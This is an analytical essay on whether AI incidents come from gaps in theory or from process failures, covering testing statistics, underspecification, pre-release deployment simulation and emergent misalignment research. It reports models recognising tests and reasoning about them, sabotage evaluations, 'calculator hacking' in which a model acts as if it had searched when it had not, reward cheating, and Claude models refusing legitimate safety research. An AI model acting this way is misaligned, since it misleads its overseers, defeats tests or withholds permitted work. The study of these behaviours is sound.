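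This supports the usual reply to the objection, that a standing condition still matters if removing it would prevent many failures. Carbon dioxide systems like the one in Idaho put out fires by displacing oxygen, although few people would name oxygen as the cause of a fire. Suppose, purely for illustration, that opaque agents cause harm in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, and that equally capable agents that people fully understood would do so in 2. Removing the opacity would reduce incidents by

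(10 − 2) / 10 = 80%.

That would be an excellent reason to study the insides of networks. It would not establish that every incident happens partly because we don't understand the mechanism, since some would happen even if we did, and we couldn't tell which ones from the rates alone. Nobody can currently measure these rates for the most advanced models, because there is no equally capable, fully understood model to compare them with, and there may never be one. Wolfram, whom Ball quotes, thinks that networks forced to be understandable would probably lose the kind of success that networks have had so far.

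### Safety as a property of the whole system

Another objection comes from system safety, a discipline that studies how machines, operators, managers and regulators interact. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, the first of which is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives examples of both. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Very accurate facial recognition can still do grave harm if its users want to persecute someone. If safety depends on the whole system, asking why a network produced a bad output may miss most of what went wrong.

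Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that disasters result from inherently unforeseeable interactions, and argue that people usually knew about the hazards and did not act. They also think that AI is less novel than many of its developers suppose, and that surprising behaviour is common in any complex system that people understand poorly. One of their examples is a healthcare program that estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. Black patients in the US had far less spent on them for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure was hiding it, a mistake that would have done the same damage in a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

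Misuse is an even clearer exception to the partial claim. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI safety is not a model property* that a phishing email can look exactly like ordinary business correspondence. The malicious content is in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never receives. The model's developers could understand every unit in the network and still have no way to make it refuse only the malicious requests. However, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

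Raji and Dobbe conclude from several real accidents that the reported causes are hardly ever a technological malfunction. They chose this handful of cases to illustrate categories from the 2016 research agenda, so their paper shows that failures of this kind happen but not how common they are. All of the cases predate today's language models.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can only design controls against behaviour that somebody anticipates. System safety itself partly supports them. According to Dobbe, the controller of a process, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. A person who supervises an AI system also needs a model of the AI. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the process. People who supervise a neural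 network have a poor model of it, so by this reasoning their ignorance is a weakness in the system, just as a broken alarm would be.

Dobbe accepts much of this. Leveson's "curse of flexibility" is the tendency of software, which has no physical limits, to grow until people can no longer understand it. Dobbe considers generative AI the epitome of this curse and thinks unsafe outputs can't be ruled out at the level of the model. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that a system may be capable of more behaviours than its designers assume. Dobbe suggests that in many safety-critical settings people should use simpler models, or something other than AI, rather than wait for a theory.

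Still, people do not have to anticipate as much as the reply implies. System safety engineers define a hazard as a state that the system should never be in, whatever led to it. A shop that caps refunds at £50 does not need to know why its agent might pay out £5,000, because the cap works even if nobody foresaw the cause. Limits like this are harder to write for an agent that needs broad powers, such as one that runs a company's servers. A list of forbidden states long enough to cover every hazard will stop the agent from doing its job. The agent might also get around a limit in a way its designers did not foresee. The lack of a theory therefore matters more as developers give agents more freedom.

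### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

History supports Joel Dudley's remark that many drugs are black boxes too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing why. Researchers assign patients at random to get the drug or not, so in a large enough trial, a clear difference in results between the groups is probably due to the drug.

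In medicine, trials have often been more dependable than theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer than those who didn't take them. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though their developers usually have some theory of why they should work. This suggests that an early theory of neural networks would not be a substitute for testing either.

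If doctors can use drugs safely in this way, the lack of a known mechanism does not by itself cause incidents. Regulators could approve an AI system only for the tasks on which trials had shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against letting unexplained medical AI act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

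The main reply is that drugs stay the same for decades, so evidence about them accumulates. Doctors prescribe the same lithium they did fifty years ago. Evidence about airliners accumulates too, because their designs change slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, and the results for one model may not hold for the next. A drug also has a dose and a stated purpose, while people ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything. Trials are also less reliable if a model might deceive its testers. Amodei compares looking for deception by talking to a model to asking people whether they are terrorists.

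These differences are real, but developers choose how quickly to replace their models. A company that releases a new model before finishing its trials could have waited, and if it knew the risk, releasing early was a process failure. It is harder to blame haste for the range of uses or the possibility of deception. A company could restrict its model to tasks it had tested, but the model would then no longer be general-purpose.

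### The hindsight problem

Without a theory that predicts where a model will fail, developers have to find out by testing, which makes incidents difficult to classify afterwards. Some test would have revealed whatever the model did, if only by putting it in exactly the same situation. A critic can therefore blame any incident on a missing test, even if it happened because nobody understood the mechanism behind the model's behaviour. A developer who missed a test can instead blame that lack of understanding, because nobody had predicted that precise behaviour.

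Some reactions to the 2026 agent incidents describe both a process failure and a lack of theory. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, asked why companies were surprised when models exploited holes in a reward system after tens of thousands of runs. That sounds like a process failure. But they also described frontier AI systems as poorly understood, "both theoretically and practically", which might explain the surprise.

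Recommending complete testing does not help much. Kroll and colleagues say it would have revealed the FDIV bug, which made some Intel Pentium chips divide certain numbers incorrectly. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to try, but engineers could have checked every entry in the small lookup table that contained the fault. They knew the table mattered because they had designed the circuit around it. Nobody has a comparable list of places to check in a neural network, so a developer can always run more tests without knowing whether they are the right ones.

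Dobbe discusses hindsight bias, in which investigators who know the outcome tend to dwell on what people did wrong and forget what seemed sensible at the time. Lipton offers a way to guard against it. He argues that people usually judge whether an act made harm more likely given the circumstances when the person acted. Someone who leaves a small fire unattended has not normally caused a forest fire if an unexpected hurricane spreads the flames. But if the person had seen a reliable forecast of the hurricane, leaving the fire was a cause.

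Whether a skipped test counts as a cause also depends on what warnings there were. The European liability directive is stricter than Lipton, since it would count a forecast that the person could have read but did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. For example, people may be legally responsible for a bite from a dangerous dog whether or not they understand how its brain works.

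To tell a missing test from a mechanism gap, investigators therefore need evidence that dates from before the incident. Several kinds would be useful.

| Evidence from before the incident | Points to a process failure | Points to a mechanism gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and incident reports | They described this kind of failure in similar models | They described nothing close to it |
| The developer's test records | Staff planned the right test but skipped it, or ignored the result | The model passed sensible tests for this kind of failure |
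| Internal messages | Staff raised the concern and managers overruled them | Staff discussed other dangers in detail but not this one |
| Forecasts by outside experts | Several experts named the behaviour | Experts considered it and thought it unlikely |
| Practice at other companies | Others routinely ran the test | Nobody ran it |

A pass on a sensible test is probably the best evidence of a gap in understanding, because it shows that people looked for the problem and did not find it. Boeing's 150,000 pressurisations of a 737 fuselage are an example. Internal messages that don't mention a danger are weaker evidence, because staff may have known about it and kept quiet. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations in which employees hide bad news. Every company in an industry may also have neglected the same obvious test.

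Investigators could supplement these records with an experiment. They could give the documents from before an incident to several competent teams that had not heard about it, and ask what each would test on a realistic budget. If most of them proposed the crucial test, the developer could have thought of it too. Amodei describes a similar exercise that Anthropic ran for a different purpose. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with tools for examining the network's internals. But those teams knew that the model had a fault, while a developer preparing an ordinary release does not know whether there is one.

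## What theory and testing can predict about a trained network

Developers can predict a large network's average performance before they train it, but not which unwanted behaviours it will have or when these will appear, so they rely on tests. How much a test can establish depends on how many trials it includes, how closely they resemble real use, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

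### Scaling laws

The most reliable predictions concern a language model's *loss*, which is the error −log *p* from pretraining, averaged over text the network has not seen. A common formula is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in word fragments. *E* is the loss left even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can always guess the next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a network and too little text. Developers train a series of small models to estimate the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β, then apply the formula to a much larger one. If α were 0.3, a network with ten times as many weights would have about half as much loss from its limited size, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The computing needed for training grows roughly with *N* times *D*, so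 the formula also helps developers divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more text.

These *scaling laws* hold over many orders of magnitude. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* treats them as one of the few exceptions to a general shortage of theories that predict how networks behave far from tested conditions. They are still only patterns in measurements. According to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, nobody knows why loss follows this pattern, and no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began as patterns in measurements, and scientists explained them later.

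The average loss also barely reflects rare events. Suppose a critical situation comes up once in every million fragments of text, and a model gives the right continuation there a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. Its loss at that point rises by log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, but this adds only 0.0000062 to the average, which a developer would not notice. The formula describes pretraining, but much of what users see depends on the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come afterwards.

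A developer can forecast the loss of next year's model without knowing whether an agent built on it will delete the wrong files, or what would cause it to. For instance, experts did not foresee emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. People can easily construct *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a network fail, but have trouble describing in general which changes will cause a failure.

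### Why the classical theory failed

Computer scientists once hoped for guarantees about how a trained model would perform on new data. From the 1980s, the main approach was *statistical learning theory*, which produced *generalisation bounds*. These limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on the ones it learned from. In one of the simplest, a training method chooses among |*H*| possible models using *n* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

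test error ≤ training error + √[(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

The last term grows with the number of possible models, because a method that chooses from more models is more likely to find one that fits the training examples by luck. The term shrinks as the number of examples grows.

For neural networks, the term is far too large. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln |*H*| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the last term is about 15. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Theorists preferred more refined measures of complexity, but these also implied that such networks should fail on new data. Yet by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of weights recognised new photographs better than any other method.

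Theorists responded by looking for another sense in which trained networks were simple, such as having small weights. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues damaged this programme with *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which won a best-paper award at a leading conference in 2017. In their main experiment, described in the blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), they replaced the labels in standard collections of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary networks as usual. The networks memorised all the random labels in one collection, CIFAR10. On the much larger ImageNet, a network got 95.2% of the random training labels right. Standard techniques for discouraging memorisation made little difference.

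Any bound that ignores the data must also hold when the labels are random. If each image is randomly given one of ten labels, no model can get more than about 10% of new images right. A network that has memorised such a training set has a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, and a valid bound has to allow for that gap. The same network and training method also work on the true labels, so a bound that depends only on the network and method has to allow a 90% error there too, although real networks do far better.

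The experiment did not rule out a theory that takes the data into account. Natural photographs and human language have a lot of structure, and networks evidently use it, but nobody has a good mathematical description of that structure.

### Whether a new theory is coming

Simon and 13 colleagues think a theory is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. They acknowledge that people still train networks largely by trial and error and that understanding "remains primitive". But in their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Researchers wrote the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step, which is more than scientists can do with most complex systems.

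Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and realistic ones also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Each step of training changes the weights by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. In larger networks, if every step uses the whole training set instead of the small batches that developers normally use, the *sharpness* of the error (how steeply it curves as the weights change) typically rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there. Theory partly explains why. If the error had a simple bowl shape, each step would overshoot by more than the last once sharpness exceeded that value, but more complicated curvature pushes the weights back towards flatter regions. Other results help engineers transfer settings from small networks to large ones without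 searching for them again.

Researchers have tried to develop such a theory for decades, which some people take as a sign that there isn't one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has only recently worked well enough to provide much to explain, that major sciences usually took several decades to develop, and that steam engines came before thermodynamics.

*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a more sceptical blog post about their paper, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew. The rules for transferring settings are the main practical success, but engineers could have found them by experiment or with simpler reasoning. Engineers who spoke to the reviewer had not found the theory useful for large language models. The post also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding what a particular network has learned.

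Simon and colleagues would partly agree with that last objection. They want a theory of averages and broad statistics, and say it should not try to describe everything. They compare their own work to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. Of the three, the study of goals and personality is closest to most AI incidents.

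A successful theory of deep learning might do less to prevent incidents than people expect. The argument that every incident stems partly from not understanding the network's mechanisms assumes that a theory would have let people predict the behaviour. An engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate how much work a quantity of steam can do, but not to find out which boiler has a corroded plate. Learning mechanics could similarly succeed as a theory without predicting that a particular agent would exceed its instructions. It could still help indirectly by giving researchers firmer methods for studying a network's internal mechanisms, which is one of its supporters' aims.

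### Identical training, different behaviour

Even standard testing on new examples can miss important differences between models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but developers keep it back for testing. Since the procedure cannot distinguish between these models, arbitrary details determine which one the developer gets. One such detail is the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

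The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best copy would have beaten the worst by about ten points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

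The average could have fallen without underspecification, because training data sometimes mislead every copy in the same way. For example, doctors often mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, and one network trained on such photographs came to rely on the ink when diagnosing cancer. Changing the seed would probably not have helped, because the ink was correlated with cancer in those photographs. The large spread between copies, however, means that some versions of the same system are better than others in unfamiliar conditions, and that the usual test can't identify them. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in models for detecting eye disease. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for images from familiar types of camera, but not for images from a type absent from training.

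Recent systems have the same weakness. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model on 460 hours of recorded speech, using six random seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words the model got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a public collection from another source, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, varied by 4.68 points.

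All six runs began with identical weights, so the starting point could not explain the difference. Training also switches off some units at random, but most of the variation remained when the researchers disabled this. The order of the training examples is the most likely explanation, although the researchers could not rule out tiny differences in how the chips added up numbers. A larger and more varied training set reduced the variation without eliminating it. The study covers one family of models in one language.

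Some behaviours vary much more than others between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, but they failed to give their answers in the requested form 3%, 10% and 41% of the time.

Evidence also suggests that large-scale training is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found them highly consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models with different seeds became less alike during training, and that the larger ones then became more alike again while the smallest did not. The models' predictions agreed more reliably on common words than on rare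 ones. These findings are compatible with the other results, because models can agree on ordinary text and still differ in unusual situations, where many incidents happen.

Underspecification makes it harder to explain why one model misbehaved and a similar one did not. The cause may be that the training examples came in a different order, which would not help anyone predict the next case. But the general problem has been publicly known since 2020, and so has the sensible precaution of testing each finished model, rather than one representative of its type, under conditions that resemble its intended use. Skipping this test is a process failure by the company, even if no one could explain how the random seed affected the network.

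### What a clean test record establishes

Testing does not require a theory of how a system works, as drug trials show. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure on another. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could reasonably be after a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

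(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Suppose a machine that reads addresses on parcels makes no mistakes on 6,000 test parcels. The upper bound is 3/6,000, or one mistake per 2,000 parcels. If a depot handles 10,000 parcels a day, the test result is consistent with up to five mistakes a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot establish that.

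Under this rule, showing that failures are extremely rare takes a huge amount of testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this point about life-critical software in 1993. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also argued that running several independently written programs side by side would not solve the problem, because nobody can measure precisely enough how often the programs would fail together.

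Language models run into this limit because so many people use them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses very large numbers of real conversations but cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling 100 million messages a day would produce 500 cases daily. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one example.

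The rule also requires the test to resemble real use. Suppose all the test parcels had printed labels, but 5% of the depot's parcels have handwritten ones, and the machine misreads a tenth of those. It will then misread at least 0.5% of all parcels, ten times the upper bound from the test. Testing more parcels with printed labels would tighten the bound without making it more accurate. Testing thousands of parcels with nearly identical labels wouldn't make it more accurate either, because those trials would not be independent.

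Unlike a parcel machine, a language model may detect signs of a test, such as an exam-style question, and respond differently. The rule of three would then give a bound on how often the model fails when it detects such signs, and more trials of the same kind would not show how often it fails otherwise.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

Few researchers have compared test results with what models do after release. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which presents a test of 37 behaviours, leaves that comparison to future work. The most detailed comparison is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, removed the last answer and had a new model write a new one. Another model then searched the new answers for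 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measured the same behaviours in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

They compared this method with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the usual test predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The simulation was right 92% of the time. Its estimates of the actual rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

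For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a much simpler forecast, that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, and it did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average, partly because many rates had barely changed. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. Developers most need warning of these larger changes, but they don't know beforehand which behaviours will be affected.

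The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If they are right, better engineering would fix much of the problem without new theory. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they retrospectively applied their method to that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

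The same study measured how easily models recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. However, in traditional tests of alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions), the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of such a test in up to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. According to automated checks, this reasoning also affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

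Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools that a coding agent would use. Given the original files and records of earlier tool responses, it imitated the tools well enough that a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. The test still does not show what the agent would do with tools that nobody had thought to include.

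The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models for a rarer and more serious behaviour, sabotaging safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models had opportunities to sabotage the research, for example by deliberately doing a task badly. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms, so no sabotage was confirmed.

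Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes because they objected to its aims. The researchers saw the same behaviour in their own work, where Sonnet 4.5 refused to format descriptions of the test scenarios and refused to help with another project until a researcher explained why it mattered. These two anecdotes suggest that the test can reveal how models behave in real use, at least for refusals. There is no similar evidence for sabotage, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when it was very confident that it wouldn't be caught.

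They also made their simulated environment so realistic that the models could barely distinguish it from real use on ordinary coding tasks, though the sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise. To explain this, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task itself. Better engineering can remove fake-looking tools and files, but a request to reduce an AI system's tendency to protect itself is unusual wherever it appears. A model might treat the same request as a test in real use too, so the result could still be informative.

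The software around a model can also affect the result. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same added software raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. A good result for a model on its own may therefore not apply to a product that contains it. Developers can address this by testing the finished product, which doesn't require a theory of neural networks.

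### What circuit-level explanations can deliver

Interpretability researchers study a network's internals, partly hoping to find problems that tests miss. They look for *features* (patterns of activity that represent something meaningful) and *circuits* (the connections through which features influence one another and the output). If a feature seems responsible for an answer, they can suppress or strengthen the feature and check whether the answer changes.

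This work has produced convincing partial explanations of some behaviours in large models. It also has practical uses, as in Anthropic's exercise with planted faults. *Quick Paper Review* reports that at least one leading company uses tools from this research in production.

The explanations are still incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers said their method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and people needed hours to understand the circuits for a few dozen words. In 2026, Simon and colleagues described interpretability as "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. Researchers don't agree on a formal definition of a feature. They often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity and that only a few features matter at any moment, but nobody knows exactly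 when these assumptions hold.

Circuit-level explanations are more useful after an incident than before one. Once investigators know which output to explain, they can look for the features behind it and test their account by changing them. Before release, developers would need to know which of countless possible behaviours to look for. Finding no circuit for deception also doesn't show that a model is safe, since the tools may have missed one. Under the right conditions, *n* tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Interpretability has no comparable bound, because nobody knows what share of a network's relevant mechanisms an inspection has covered.

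It is also unclear how far a finding about one model applies to others. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different seeds and designs learn similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases as models get larger and better. Other researchers have found that the result depends heavily on how they measure similarity. If models share circuits as well as broad patterns, other developers could use an explanation of one incident to decide what to look for in their own models.

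## Experiments on how training produces unwanted behaviour

Experiments can show what regularly causes misbehaviour, even when theory does not. If researchers train copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect, and only the copies trained on one version misbehave, they have found a mechanism in the weak sense. Since 2025, several teams have used this method to study how a narrow fault in training, either a set of bad examples or a reward for cheating, leads to broader misbehaviour.

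### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw but no comment mentioning it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology.

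To measure this, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and none of the original model's were. The researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*. They also trained other copies to rule out some simple explanations.

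| Training examples | Explanation this tests | Similar misbehaviour on other subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on programming has this effect | No |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for instance to teach a class | The flawed code is enough by itself | No |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The training wears away the habit of refusing | No |

The copies trained on requested insecure code are the most informative, because they learned from the same code and only the user's request was different. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters, not just what it writes. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar contrast in models that had no extra training. The study put eight pieces of bad advice into the prompt, either as demonstrations or as documents. With the same financial advice, 32.4%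 of the scored answers to later questions were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.7% after documents.

The effect doesn't require training on code, either. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it generate number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of them. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained models gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of a question resembled the training data. Other teams produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The effect also occurred in a base model, so it can't depend entirely on the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

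These experiments explain the misbehaviour in terms of training: bad examples with no innocent reason behind them cause a model to misbehave on other subjects. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover which subjects are affected or how often. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and say it surprised even researchers in the field, so a developer who ran into it before February 2025 would have had good reason to call it a mechanism gap.

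### Replications and failures to replicate

Attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in all four models tested, with each of three sets of bad examples. Changes to the pretraining data had made some of these models behave much better beforehand, but didn't protect them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) became misaligned consistently across random seeds. It also cites a study by Dickson that found misalignment rates well below 1%.

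Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mainly in the largest models, and Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker models but a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable successor to GPT-4o. Differences in measurement probably contribute too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the overall rate depends on the judge, the score that counts as misaligned and the choice of questions, and two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. The 20% figure comes from eight chosen questions, so it does not predict what share of a product's answers would be harmful. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict harm in practice.

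### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined GPT-4o's internals to explain emergent misalignment. They first reproduced it by training on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

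The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down the activity in one layer of a model into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they intervened on them. If **h** is the activity in the layer and **d** is the direction that corresponds to a feature, *steering* replaces **h** with

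**h** + α**d**,

where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Strong steering makes a model incoherent, so the researchers kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

Ten features had the largest effects. One, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, usually activates on passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones without error. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

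According to the researchers, a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because such a character would be likely to produce those examples. That character also has other bad habits, which then appear on unrelated subjects.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. The researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the retraining may have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without undoing what caused it.

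In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The misbehaviour seemed to disappear within 40 safe examples and did not return when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and they concluded that most of the apparent rapid recovery came from the difference in length. This is a reason for caution about quick cures, because the effect of a superficial property of the examples can easily look like a change in values. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which involved a different model and data.

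The toxic persona feature has also helped researchers find signs of problems that the usual tests missed. When they mixed good and bad examples in the training data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, but the usual tests detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on real programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but in other tests it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more than it had before that training.

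OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens features normally active when a model acts as a helpful assistant. Strengthening one of these features reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model in the study, with almost no loss of coherence. Suppressing such features in a normal model usually did much less to cause misalignment, so having them seems to protect against bad behaviour more than losing them causes it.

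This goes deeper than a training-level explanation but only begins to provide a circuit-level one. It identifies features that influence the answers, but not how the network computes those features or how they interact. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) makes the related point that similar directions in several misaligned models need not come from the same components. The OpenAI researchers also acknowledge that they had an easy case. Unlike a developer checking a new model, they knew which behaviour to explain, could produce it at will, and were comparing the same model before and after a short period of training.

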